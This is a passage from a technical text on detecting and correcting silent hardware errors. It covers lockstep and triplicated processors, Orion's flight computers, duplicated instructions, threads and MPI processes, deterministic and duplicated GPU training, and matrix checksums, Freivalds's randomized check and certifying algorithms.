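The table shows how the overhead accumulates in a modern chip, using five versions of the microcontroller in *Who Checks the Checker?*. The last column shows how many of the faults injected into the logic gates, outside the memory, caused a failure.

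| Protection | Chip area | Highest clock speed | Faults that caused failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00× | 112 MHz | 4.70% |
| ECC memory | 1.22× | 108 MHz | 4.31% |
| ECC memory and three voting cores | 1.66× | 95 MHz | 0.75% |
| A suitable method for each part, with overlaps | 2.71× | 62 MHz | 0.12% |
| Nearly everything triplicated, memory included | 3.48× | 70 MHz | 0.12% |

Tripling the cores added only 0.44 to the relative area, because the core was a fifth of the original chip and memory was half of it. Complete triplication took up 28% more area than the combination of methods and gave the same failure rate, mainly because ECC protects memory with far fewer extra bits than two more copies would need. Speed also fell, because signals take longer to arrive when they pass through voters and encoders. One small input-output block grew to 6.2 times its size under fine-grained triplication,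 because it was mostly registers, each of which needed voters. This increase is close to the factor of six that Lyons and Vanderkulk had calculated for modules no bigger than their voters.

A designer can save area by triplicating only the parts of a core where faults do the most harm. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) reports that this increases area by 58% and dynamic power by 22%, while triplicating the full core increases area by about 180%. On the study's own scale of reliability gain, selective triplication scores 0.82 and full triplication scores 0.93. Duplicating the selected parts instead increases area by 23% and scores 0.55.

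Another option is to use cores that the chip already has. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (Rogenmoser, Tortorella and colleagues, 2023) describes a 12-core processor for spacecraft that can run its cores separately, in pairs or in threes, and can switch between these modes while a program is running. The comparison hardware adds only 1.3% more area, or 9.4% with extra registers that cut recovery from 363 clock cycles to 24. The main drawback is lower speed. On matrix multiplication, the chip performs 1,160 million operations per second with independent cores, 617 million in pairs and 414 million in threes. Switching modes suits a satellite that needs protection while it fires a thruster but not while it compresses photographs.

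### Lockstep in cars and servers

Lockstep processors are common in cars, where a wrong command to the brakes could kill someone. Wang and colleagues name Renesas's RH850 and Arm's Cortex-R52 as commercial examples. Arm has reported more than 1.5 billion devices with Cortex-R processors, in cars, factories, storage and medical equipment, though not all of these processors necessarily run in lockstep.

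According to Wang and colleagues, lockstep needs more than twice the area and power of a single core. This overhead is acceptable for the small cores that control brakes, but much less so for the large, fast cores that automated driving requires. To measure the effect on speed, the group filled a fixed chip area, enough for one large core and four small ones, with a lockstep pair of reduced cores. Programs took 31% to 63% longer on average than on a full-sized lockstep pair, depending on the set of test programs.

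In PEEK, a design by Wang and colleagues, a large core runs the program and small cores check it. The hardware divides the run into short segments. For each segment, a small core starts from a saved copy of the large core's registers, repeats the instructions and compares its final registers with the large core's at the end of that segment. A log supplies the values that the large core read from memory, so both cores work from the same inputs. The small cores are slower, but four of them can check different segments at the same time. The extra hardware adds 27.3% to the area and 29.4% to the power of an unprotected large core, and programs run about 2% slower than under full lockstep. PEEK's disadvantage is that it usually detects an error one to two microseconds after the fault, by which time the wrong value may have left the core. Wang and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because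 the car industry's safety standard allows milliseconds for a response.

Earlier designs of this kind repeated only the application's instructions and left the operating system out of the sphere of replication. When Wang and colleagues tested that arrangement on a set of embedded programs, coverage was below 90% for nearly all of them, enough for only the least demanding of the standard's four safety levels. Operating-system code takes up a small share of the running time, but it includes the routines that handle memory errors and restart programs that hang.

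In the 1980s, the American company Stratus built commercial servers that used replication to avoid interruptions. Each board had two processors running in lockstep, and a second board did the same work. If the outputs of the two processors on one board differed, that board switched itself off and the other continued without a pause. This arrangement, known as pair-and-spare, used four processors to do the work of one.

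### The flight computers of Orion

NASA's Orion spacecraft, which carried astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in 2026, extends this principle to four pairs of processors. NASA's *Avionics and Software* describes two vehicle management computers, each with two flight computer modules. Each module contains two processors that check each other, so eight processors run the flight software in parallel, as Logan Kugler explains in an article quoted in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026).

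If the two processors in a module disagree, the module "fails silent", meaning it stops all output. It then resets itself, gets the spacecraft's position and current activity from the other modules, and rejoins them. NASA gives a limit of 22 seconds for the whole sequence. Meanwhile, the other modules keep flying the spacecraft, which matters most in the Van Allen belts, the zones of intense radiation around the Earth.

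Cole (2015), in *Orion spacecraft's avionics designed for reliability in deep space*, quotes NASA's avionics manager, Matthew Lemke, contrasting Orion with the space shuttle, whose four computers voted. Orion's four modules send commands independently, without voting, and the units that operate the valves and thrusters follow a priority list. They use the command from computer 1 if there is one, otherwise the one from computer 2, and so on. The commands travel over three separate network links, any one of which is enough.

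This arrangement can tolerate more failures than a vote, because Orion can fly on one module while a vote needs a majority of working computers. Suppose each processor works throughout a mission with probability 0.9 and none is repaired. A pair then works with probability 0.81, and at least one of four pairs works with probability 1 − 0.19⁴ = 0.9987, compared with 0.972 for three processors and a vote. However, Orion depends heavily on the comparison inside each module. If computer 1 sent a wrong command that its own comparison had missed, the thrusters would execute it even if the other three modules had produced a different command. NASA's *There's A Traitor Among Us* reports that the rocket that launches Orion uses voting, so NASA has not settled on one method for all its vehicles.

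### What every copy has in common

Replication gives any program the same protection without changes, whether it is a database, a compiler or a neural network, because the comparator only compares the processors' outputs, regardless of what they mean. With three copies, it also masks errors immediately. No other method combines these two advantages. ECC is just as quick but covers only stored or transmitted bits, and rerunning a program in software takes extra time before there are results to compare.

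Comparing the outputs of replicated processors doesn't catch an error in the input they share, because they all produce the same result from it. If Facebook's decompression service had run on a lockstep pair while core 59 calculated the file sizes elsewhere, both processors would have received the same wrong size and skipped the same file.

All copies also usually share a power supply and a clock. A brief voltage drop could cause the same error in two synchronized cores, and the comparator would not detect it because their outputs would match. Some designers therefore run one core a few cycles behind the other, so that a disturbance affects them at different points in the program.

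Simply replicating the clock can make a machine less reliable. If three clock generators each drive one copy of every module, the failure of one generator stops a third of the machine and leaves no redundancy anywhere. Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated that, if the generators are equally reliable and there are no voters on the clock signals, one shared generator is better for missions longer than about a fifth of the mean life of the unprotected modules it drives.

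All eight of Orion's main processors would share any bug in their software, so NASA added a backup computer of a different type with independently developed software.

The main objection to duplicating a training cluster is the amount of extra computing it requires. The 60-day job on 10,000 GPUs considered earlier would have about seven detected incidents of silent corruption on average. Duplicating the cluster would take another 14.4 million GPU-hours, or about two million per incident. Duplication would also expose errors missed by the detector used for that estimate, but the operator could use the same GPU-hours to train a second model.

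## Running the same computation twice in software

A program can also do its work twice on existing hardware and compare the results. Like hardware replication, this protects any program, but it mainly adds running time rather than equipment. Designers can duplicate single instructions, threads or whole processes. Larger units make it easier to run the second copy on different hardware, but an error can spread further before the results are compared.

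### Duplicated instructions

In error detection by duplicated instructions (EDDI), the compiler adds a second copy of each calculation that uses different registers. Suppose a program multiplies a width by a height and stores the area. The processor computes w × h from one set of registers and w′ × h′ from another, then compares the two products just before the store. If a particle has flipped a bit in one of them, the products differ and the program jumps to an error routine. EDDI also keeps a second copy of the data in memory.

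*SWIFT* (Reis, Chang and colleagues, 2005) leaves out the second copy of the data because ECC already protects memory. It adds a check on control flow, the order in which a program moves between blocks of instructions. If a bit flip sends the program to the wrong block, both copies of each calculation there will agree, even though neither should have run. SWIFT therefore gives each block a number, and the program checks on entry that it has reached the intended block.

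Executing twice as many instructions can take less than twice as long, because a modern processor has slots for starting several instructions in each clock cycle and most programs leave some of them empty. Reis and colleagues use the empty slots for the duplicate instructions. They tested the method on Intel's Itanium 2, which has many empty slots. Detecting errors this way makes programs take about 1.4 times as long.

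A particle can still change the product after the comparison and before the store. A single load from memory supplies both w and w′, so if the processor corrupts the value before copying it, both products will be wrong. Library code that hasn't been recompiled has no protection. Chang, Reis and August point out in *Automatic Instruction-Level Software-Only Recovery* that earlier methods at this level detected errors but did not correct them. The two copies also run on the same core, often on the same multiplier, so a permanent fault can affect both in the same way.

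### Redundant threads

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor can run alongside others. In redundant multithreading, a leading thread runs the program and a trailing thread repeats its calculations. *A Survey on Multithreading Alternatives for Soft Error Fault Tolerance* (Oz and Arslan, 2019) describes how compilers produce both threads from one program. When the program needs a value from memory, the leading thread sends the address to the trailing thread, which compares it with its own. The leading thread then loads the value and sends that too, so both threads calculate from the same input. When the program stores a value, the trailing thread checks the value and the address against its own.

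All this communication takes time, and the systems in the survey differ mainly in how they handle it.

| System | Main feature | Tested on | Running time compared with the unprotected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMT | Sends values in batches | Simulated multicore processor | About 2.86× |
| DAFT | Leading thread usually continues without waiting for the check | Six-core Intel Xeon | About 1.38× |
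| COMET | Uses a faster queue between the threads | Quad-core Intel Core i5 | About 2.85× |
| EXPERT | Repeats memory accesses as well as arithmetic | Simulated processor | About 5× |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran different programs on different machines. DAFT's speed does not seem to have reduced its coverage, which was 99.93% in its own tests, compared with 99.79% for SRMT. DAFT slows a program about as much as duplicating instructions does, and it also occupies a second core, but it can expose a permanent fault in one core if the operating system runs the two threads on different cores.

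SRMT and DAFT rely on ECC for memory, and in both, only the leading thread makes requests to the operating system, such as writing a file. EXPERT covers more of the path to memory because its checking thread reads back each value the main thread has stored and compares it with its own. This helps explain why EXPERT is the slowest of the four.

On GPUs, threads run in groups that share the circuits for fetching and decoding instructions. Oz and Arslan describe a compiler that can place the duplicate threads in the same group as the originals or in another group. Only duplicates in another group protect the shared circuits, but they run more slowly because the two copies have to exchange results through the GPU's main memory.

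### Replicated processes

Copying a whole process, which is a running program with its own memory, requires no changes to the program's instructions, so it works even when the source code is unavailable. Romain, an operating-system service covered in the same survey, runs several copies of a program and stops each one when it makes a request to the operating system. Once all the copies have reached the request, Romain compares their states, carries out the request once and returns the same result to every copy.

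Scientific programs on large clusters usually consist of many processes that exchange messages through a standard library interface called MPI. *Detection and Correction of Silent Data Corruption for Large-Scale High-Performance Computing*, by Fiala, Mueller and Engelmann, presents redMPI, which intercepts and compares these messages. A job that normally has 128 processes starts with 256 or 384, but the program behaves as if there were still 128.

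The simplest way to compare messages is to send each one from every copy of the sender to every copy of the receiver, which turns one message into four with two copies and nine with three. redMPI sends less data by using hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a whole message, and it will almost certainly change if any bit of the message does. With three copies of each process, each copy of the sender sends its full message to the receiver copy with the same number and its hash to the next one, so copy 0 sends its hash to copy 1, copy 1 to copy 2, and copy 2 to copy 0. Each receiver computes the hash of the message it got and compares it with the hash it got from a different sender.

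Suppose copy 1 of the sender makes an error. Copy 1 of the receiver then has a wrong message and a correct hash, while copy 2 has a correct message and a wrong hash. Both find a mismatch and contact each other. Because hashes always go to the next copy in the ring, the positions of the two receivers show that copy 2 has the correct message. Copy 2 then sends that message to copy 1. With only two copies, redMPI can report a mismatch but can't correct it.

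In tests with up to 512 processes before replication, redMPI made programs take between 0% and about 30% longer. An earlier draft by Fiala and colleagues gave 13% to 62%, so the result depends on the implementation and the choice of programs. These percentages exclude the extra processors, which double or triple the computing resources needed, though on very large machines replication may still be more efficient than checkpoints alone. The overhead grows with the share of time a program spends communicating. When the researchers divided one fixed problem among more processes, the overhead of a second copy rose from 2.2% with 128 processes to 10.6% with 512.

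Fiala and colleagues tested redMPI's error correction by flipping bits in messages and in the memory behind them. In one run with three copies, a single flip led to 6,242 wrong messages, and redMPI corrected all of them. In a harsher test, where flips could hit any copy, two of ten runs stopped because two copies of the same process were corrupt at once, which left no majority.

redMPI also reported errors during the timing tests, when no faults were being injected. The cause was defective memory in one of the cluster's machines. ECC could not fully correct the memory errors, and the operating system's memory monitor detected them only some of the time. The researchers had placed the copies of each process on separate machines, so the healthy copies produced different messages from the faulty one.

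redMPI detects an error only if it reaches a message. A process that corrupts its results and writes them straight to a file goes unchecked, and redMPI also assumes that the network is reliable. If an error makes one copy take a different path through the program, that copy may send different messages from the others, and the comparison itself can then break down.

### Why the two runs must be deterministic

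Comparing results bit for bit works only if a program produces identical results on every fault-free run, and many programs don't. One reason is that computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A comparator would raise a false alarm even though neither run had a hardware error.

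Zheng and colleagues describe several ways this happens in training. In some GPU operations, many threads add numbers to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. When GPUs add up their gradients, the communication library uses an order that suits the network, and a failed network card can change that order. Training software also divides the work differently on a smaller cluster and may use different kernels. In one test, scaling down the job changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. Training also uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, so both runs need the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence.

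ByteDance made its training deterministic by recording the random sequences, turning off automatic kernel selection and fixing the order of communication. Its engineers also rewrote kernels whose results depended on the timing of threads. The model still trains on shuffled data, but a second run can reproduce the shuffle. These settings stay on during normal training, so engineers can replay any suspicious step exactly.

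According to Zheng and colleagues, deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The main drawback was probably the work of rewriting the kernels, which the 0.01% does not include. A team that can't rewrite its fastest kernels to be deterministic could lose more speed.

redMPI has to solve similar problems for scientific programs. Many of these use the time of day as a random seed, and two machines rarely read exactly the same time. redMPI therefore lets one copy read the clock and gives its answer to the others. If a program accepts the next message from any sender, one copy determines which message that is and the others wait for the same one. A program that takes its random seed from another source may need changes to its code.

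Programs with several threads add another difficulty, because the threads may access shared data in a different order in each copy. Locks let only one thread at a time access the data, and an extension of Romain makes the threads take these locks in the same order in every copy.

### When a second run repeats the error

If fault-free runs produce the same result, a second run can reveal a fault only when the fault makes the results differ. Transient faults do this, but whether a permanent fault does depends on how consistently it causes an error.

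Let p be the share of runs in which a defective device gives a wrong result for a particular input. Assume that the runs are independent and that the wrong result is always the same. If the first run is wrong, a second run on the same device gives the right result, exposing the error, with probability 1 − p. For core 59's errors, p was 1, so a second run would not expose them. For a fault with p = 0.1, a second run would expose nine errors out of ten. Among ByteDance's defective GPUs, p ranged from nearly 0 to 1, so a second run on the same GPU would expose nearly every error on some of them and none on others.

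Real faults can make a repeat either less or more likely to expose an error than these assumptions imply. Errors often come in bursts, so an immediate repeat is more likely to be wrong too than one made an hour later. But two wrong results may differ, which also produces a mismatch. Conditions on the chip can also change between runs, as with the simulated fault that corrupted only the first of two identical multiplications.

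Repeating a computation on the same device mainly misses faults that cause the same error nearly every time. Replaying the work on another device exposes these faults quickly, because a single replay of the right input is enough, but occasional replays would seldom catch rare errors. An operator could therefore repeat everything on the same GPU to catch rare errors and occasionally replay part of the job on a different GPU to catch consistent ones.

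The two copies can also run on different circuits within one core. BlackJack, a processor design in Oz and Arslan's survey, reorders the trailing thread's instructions so that they run on different units from the leading thread's. It covers 97% of permanent faults on average and slows programs by 33%, but it requires changes to the processor.

ByteDance's diagnosis system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes of their results. If the hashes disagree and there is no majority, it adds a third group of healthy machines. The method fails if every group makes the same error, which Zheng and colleagues consider unlikely because GPU defects are rare and occur independently.

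### Fitting a second copy into a training run

ByteDance's system repeats work only after something looks wrong. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to run every operation of a training job twice without doubling the training time. It gets most of the extra time it needs from work that GPUs already repeat and from periods when their arithmetic units are idle.

The repeated work comes from a common way of saving memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all would take too much memory, so training software often keeps only a few and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. (Engineers call this activation checkpointing, but it is unrelated to saving a program's state for recovery.)

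Suppose a segment of the model has four operations, and the GPU keeps only the input of the first and the output of the fourth. In ordinary training, the GPU later repeats the first three operations. With SpareTrain, it also repeats the fourth and compares the new output with the stored one, so a single comparison covers the whole segment. Repeating the last operation sometimes requires extra communication between GPUs. Where running the operations twice at the outset would be faster, SpareTrain does that instead.

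The gradient calculations in the backward pass have no such second copy, but a GPU's arithmetic units are often idle while it exchanges data with other GPUs or waits for other GPUs in a pipeline, where each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers. SpareTrain postpones the duplicate operations and runs them in these gaps. Their inputs have to stay in memory until then, so for some groups of operations SpareTrain keeps only the values at the group's boundaries and recomputes the others. If memory is still short, it repeats the shortest operations immediately.

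A planner measures the time and memory each operation needs and assigns the duplicates to gaps before training starts. In models divided into experts, each GPU's workload changes from step to step, so the planner makes some assignments during training.

Park and colleagues tested SpareTrain on up to 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, using three large models (Llama-3-70B, Mistral-Large and Llama-4-Scout) and memory limits of 80, 94 and 141 GB per GPU. SpareTrain had 3% to 14% overhead compared with unprotected training, and its throughput was 12% to 35% higher than with plain duplication. In one configuration, it kept 93% of the unprotected throughput, compared with 72% for plain duplication. Plain duplication keeps more than half the throughput because it does not repeat the communication between GPUs, which takes up part of each step.

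Every operation runs twice on the same GPU. A GPU with a fault like core 59's would make the same error both times, and the comparison would pass. Park and colleagues describe the result as complete detection of silent corruption, which is true only in the sense that every operation is repeated. The delay between the two runs should help with errors that come in short bursts.

If the same overhead applied to the 60-day job on 10,000 GPUs, SpareTrain would require about 0.45 to 2.3 million extra GPU-hours. That is roughly 60,000 to 320,000 per expected incident, compared with two million for a duplicate cluster. But tests on 32 GPUs can't establish the overhead for thousands. The idle time available depends on the network and how engineers divide the model, so a large job could have more of it or, after careful tuning, hardly any.

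A test on 32 GPUs is also too small to show how many naturally occurring errors the method would catch. At the rate AEGIS detected in production, that many GPUs would have one incident about every seven years.

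## Building a check into the algorithm

Replicated hardware and repeated runs protect any program because they do not depend on what it computes. A designer who knows what the program computes can often check the result with much less work. Casting out nines, a centuries-old check on long multiplication, is a simple example. To check that 43 × 12 = 516, one adds the digits of each number until a single digit is left, which turns 43 into 7, 12 into 3 and 516 into 3. Since 7 × 3 is 21, which also reduces to 3, the answer passes. An answer of 517 would fail, but 561 would pass, because swapping two digits does not change their sum. For two numbers of n digits each, long multiplication takes about n² steps and the check only about n.

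Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) relies on such properties. Most ABFT research concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model.

### Matrix checksums step by step

*Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) introduced the method for machines with many processors. As an example, suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). To compute each entry of their product C, a computer multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds the results. The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

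Before multiplying, the program adds a row to A that holds the sum of each column, (4, 6). It also adds a column to B that holds the sum of each row, 11 and 15. It then multiplies the extended matrices in the usual way:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The program computed the checksum 93 as 3 × 11 + 4 × 15, without using the entries 43 and 50, yet it equals their sum. This works for any two matrices. If e is a column of ones, multiplying a matrix by e adds up each of its rows, and

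(AB)e = A(Be).

The left side sums each row of the finished product, while the right side uses only A and the row sums of B. The same holds for columns, with eᵀ(AB) = (eᵀA)B, where eᵀ is a row of ones.

Suppose a faulty circuit produces 47 instead of 43. Row 2 adds up to 97, but its checksum is 93, and column 1 adds up to 66, but its checksum is 62. Row 1 and column 2 still match. The error must be where row 2 and column 1 cross, and both sums are too large by 4, so the program subtracts 4 from 47 to recover 43. If the wrong number is itself a checksum, say 90 instead of 93, the mismatches are in row 2 and in the checksum column, and the program replaces the checksum.

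Huang and Abraham prove that any two valid checksum matrices of the same size differ in at least four entries. A matrix with one wrong entry is therefore closer to the correct matrix than to any other valid one, so the error can be corrected. The common ECC for memory also has a minimum distance of four, measured in bits.

The division of work matters too, because a processor that makes an error could also compute the sum meant to reveal it. In Huang and Abraham's design for a grid of processors, each processor computes one entry, and the processors in the next row add up the entries. An n × n product needs 2n + 1 extra processors, so a grid of 10,000 processors (n = 100) grows by 201, or about 2%.

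### Cost in arithmetic and in memory traffic

Each of the n² entries in a product takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or about 2n³ operations altogether. A one-sided check compares only the row sums, Ce and A(Be). It takes about n² additions to sum the rows of B, 2n² operations to multiply A by those sums, and n² additions to sum the rows of C. The extra arithmetic, as a share of the product, is

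4n² / 2n³ = 2/n.

If the check weights the entries differently instead of just adding them, each of the two sums takes 2n² operations and the share rises to 3/n. In the 2 × 2 example, the plain check takes 10 operations and the product takes 12, so the check saves almost nothing. For n = 4,096, a typical size in language models, the plain check adds 0.05% to the operation count.

Measured overheads are much higher, because a GPU computes far faster than it moves data. Figures for NVIDIA's H100 in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) imply that the chip does roughly 148 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Multiplication suits such a chip because it can use each number many times after loading it, whereas the check uses each number only once or twice. Reading A and B at two bytes per number and C at four means moving 8n² bytes, which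 takes as long as about 1,200n² operations. On that estimate, the check adds about 14% to the running time for n = 4,096, almost 300 times its share of the arithmetic.

The product needs four bytes per number because GPUs normally add in 32-bit precision and then round the results to 16 bits, and this rounding can remove the evidence of an error. Napolean and colleagues calculate that writing out the 32-bit product and rounding it later adds 58% to the multiplication when each entry is a sum of 768 terms, 11% for 4,096 terms and 3.1% for 14,336. They also timed their own check, which took between 0.78 and 3.06 milliseconds for products that took between 0.35 and 12.47 milliseconds. For the fastest product, the check must have taken more than twice as long as the multiplication, and for the slowest, at most a quarter as long.

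Other measured overheads are also higher than the operation counts alone would suggest. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for ordinary checksums on an older NVIDIA GPU, the V100. Finding and correcting a single error took 18% to 29% extra time, although the checksums add less than 1% to the arithmetic for matrices of that size. A check can avoid some of the memory traffic by computing its sums while the data is already on the chip. Napolean and colleagues cite a custom multiplication routine that does this and takes 8.89% longer on average than NVIDIA's library. Outside engineers cannot add checksums to NVIDIA's library itself because its code is closed.

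On GPUs, then, ABFT does not always add much less running time than careful duplication. SpareTrain repeats every operation of a training job and adds 3% to 14% to the running time. That range is not directly comparable with the ABFT percentages, which are for single multiplications, but the two are far closer than one would expect from the operation counts.

The problem is worse when a trained language model generates text. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that generation is already limited mainly by memory speed, leaving little spare capacity for the extra reads. The study therefore protects only multiplications whose output is no wider than their input, on the evidence that errors elsewhere often fade in later layers.

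### Errors that cancel out

A sum cannot reveal errors that add up to zero. If the first row of the example became (21, 20) instead of (19, 22), it would still add up to 41. A check on the row sums alone would pass, although the column sums would be off by 2 in opposite directions. With four errors, both the row and column checks can pass. In the matrix with rows (23, 18) and (39, 54), every entry is wrong by 4, but the rows still add up to the correct 41 and 93, and the columns to the correct 62 and 72.

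Huang and Abraham call such an arrangement a loop, because one can move from error to error along rows and columns and return to the start. They show that if a processor computes 2n or more entries of an n × n checksum matrix, some of those entries must form a loop. To guarantee detection of any single faulty processor, a machine has to divide the matrix among at least n²/(2n − 1) processors, or just over n/2.

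Weighted sums detect some of these patterns. If the program also computes a sum in which row 1 counts once, row 2 twice and so on, an error in row i changes the weighted sum i times as much as the plain sum. In column 1 of the example, the error of 4 in row 2 changes the weighted sum from 105 to 113. Dividing this change of 8 by the change of 4 in the plain sum gives 2, the row number, so the program can locate the error from column sums alone. But some patterns cancel in both sums. Shi and colleagues use rows with errors of +1, −2 and +1, which add up to 0 without weights and to 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 with them.

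Two errors in one column also make the division meaningless. Napolean and colleagues therefore assign the entries of the product to groups at random and keep separate sums for each group, so multiple errors usually fall into different groups. Their software recomputes a suspected entry before changing it. It computes only the plain sums on every multiplication and does the rest after an alarm.

Combining too many values into one sum weakens a check even when nothing cancels exactly. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) first combined the sums of all 4,096 rows into one number and detected none of 1,800 injected changes to signs and digits. With row-by-row comparison, the same kind of check detected 155 of 200 single sign changes. Rounding makes the two sides of the comparison differ slightly even without a fault, and in a single total that difference can hide an error confined to one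 row.

Huang and Abraham estimate how often errors would cancel and so escape detection if a single processor computed the whole matrix and filled it with random errors. At least 98.4% of such errors are detectable for n = 5 and 99.99995% for n = 20. But hardware errors are not random. In the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues, over half of the wrong values were zeros, and errors appeared at regular intervals. Errors with these patterns do not necessarily cancel more often than random ones, but the estimate does not apply to them.

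### Freivalds's randomized check

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check whose guarantee does not depend on the pattern of errors. It tosses a coin for each column to decide whether to include it in the row sums, rather than always adding up whole rows. The coin tosses form a column r of zeros and ones. The program computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. Without rounding, a correct product always passes. In the first lecture of *CSE525*, a course on randomized algorithms, Karlin, Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove that a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

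Let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. C can pass the check only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. Suppose the coin for column j is tossed last. The earlier tosses fix the other columns' contribution to entry i at some number s. Entry i is then s if r_j = 0 and s + d if r_j = 1. Because d is not zero, at most one of these values can be zero, so the last toss exposes the error with probability at least 1/2, whatever the results of the earlier tosses.

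With k independent trials, a wrong product passes all of them with probability at most 2^(−k). Twenty trials reduce that probability to less than one in a million. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to k, but the program can process the k columns together and read each matrix only once, so memory traffic grows much less. Karlin and colleagues give the proof for arithmetic with only 0 and 1, and lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh give the check for integers and fractions.

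For the row (21, 20) in place of (19, 22), the four possible outcomes of two coin tosses give:

| Columns included | Correct sum | Sum from the wrong row | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| Column 1 | 19 | 21 | Yes |
| Column 2 | 22 | 20 | Yes |
| Both | 41 | 41 | No |

The plain checksum always uses the last line of this table, so it would miss this error every time. But it always catches a single wrong entry, which random 0s and 1s miss half the time. If each number in r is chosen from −1 and 1 instead, the check also catches every single wrong entry, and the proof still works because s − d and s + d also differ. Karlin and colleagues note that choosing from k equally likely values lowers the bound on the chance of missing an error in one trial from 1/2 to 1/k.

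The probability in this proof comes from the coin tosses, so a designer does not need to know which errors the hardware makes. The program has to draw a new r each time, because a permanent fault whose errors happened to cancel under a fixed r could pass on every run. The guarantee also assumes that the machine carries out the check correctly.

### Checksums made before or after the multiplication

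Huang and Abraham add checksums to the matrices before multiplying them. Freivalds's method leaves the multiplication unchanged and checks the result afterwards, an approach known as residual checking. Le Fèvre, Herault and colleagues, in *A comparison of several fault-tolerance methods*, describe the two as essentially similar and report that both can detect, locate and correct errors. In tests on 16 processor cores, with matrices of up to 3,000 × 3,000, the two ran at about the same speed when errors were rare. Both were faster than doing the multiplication twice. As errors became more frequent, recomputing the wrong entries one at a time eventually took longer than repeating the whole optimized multiplication.

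Residual checking is easier to add to existing software because the matrices keep their size. It also extends readily to other operations. To solve many equations at once, for example, programs often split a matrix A into two triangular matrices, L and U, whose product is A. Checking the result takes a random column x and a comparison of Ax with L(Ux). (If the program reordered the rows of A first, the check has to do the same.)

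The two approaches catch different errors. Suppose the 2 in A changes to 3 after the program has computed the column sums (4, 6). The first row of the product becomes (26, 30), and the columns add up to 69 and 80 instead of 62 and 72, so the early checksums reveal the error. A residual check on the rows would miss it, because it would use the damaged A on both sides and get 56 for the first row both times.

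The opposite happens if a control fault fills the whole extended product with zeros, including the checksums. Every row and column then matches its checksum of zero. The checksums also match if the GPU skips the multiplication and leaves an earlier product and its checksums in memory. A residual check would compute the row sums 41 and 93 from A and B and detect either fault, unless the old product had the same row sums. A designer who expects faults in control logic has good reason to compute at least one checksum separately from the product.

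### Program checkers and certifying algorithms

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan generalized the idea from matrices to programs. A program checker takes a program, an input and the program's output for that input. It may run the program on other inputs, but it does not look at the code. The checker must accept the output if the program is correct on all inputs, and must reject it with high probability if the output is wrong. Freivalds's method meets this definition.

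A program checker examines the actual result of a run, so it can expose both hardware errors and bugs, including bugs that identical copies share. It does not show whether the program is correct on other inputs, whereas a proof shows that the code is correct for all inputs. Tests show only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried.

Sorting shows why some programs should return more than their result. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Checking the order takes one pass through the list, so a million items need about a million comparisons, against some 20 million to sort them. Checking that the items are the same is harder. If the input is 30, 10, 20 and the program returns 10, 10, 30, the output is in order but has lost the 20. Comparing totals would reveal this error, but not an output of 15, 15, 30, which has the same total as the input.

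The program can solve the problem by also returning each item's original position. For the correct output 10, 20, 30, those positions are 2, 3, 1. A checker confirms in one more pass that each position appears exactly once and holds the right value. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (2011), Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues call such extra evidence a certificate or witness. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a certificate w, which the user can check to confirm that y is correct for x.

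For shortest paths, the certificate is almost free. Suppose the road from A to B is 2 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km and the direct road from A to C is 7 km, all one-way. A program should report distances from A of 0, 2 and 5 km. It also names the previous stop on the best route to each place, which is A for B, and B for C. The checker starts by confirming that the distance to A is 0 and then tests two conditions:

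1. For every road, the distance to its end is at most the distance to its start plus the length of the road.
2. For every place except A, the distance equals the distance to its previous stop plus the length of the road between them.

If condition 1 holds, adding up the inequality along any route shows that the route is no shorter than the reported distance. If condition 2 also holds and all lengths are positive, following the previous stops back to A gives a route of exactly that length. A report of 7 km for C breaks condition 1, since 7 is more than 2 + 3, and a report of 4 km breaks condition 2. The checker needs only one pass over the roads and one over the places, without searching for routes. It saves much less time than the matrix check does, because good shortest-path programs are already fast. The main benefit is that the checker is much simpler than the program and so less likely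 to contain a bug.

A certificate may need different forms for different answers. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of a program that tests whether the points of a network can be divided into two groups so that every link joins points in different groups. If they can, the program returns the groups. If they can't, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of links, which makes such a division impossible. In 1995, Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher made returning certificates the design principle of LEDA, a large library of algorithms.

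### What an algorithmic check leaves exposed

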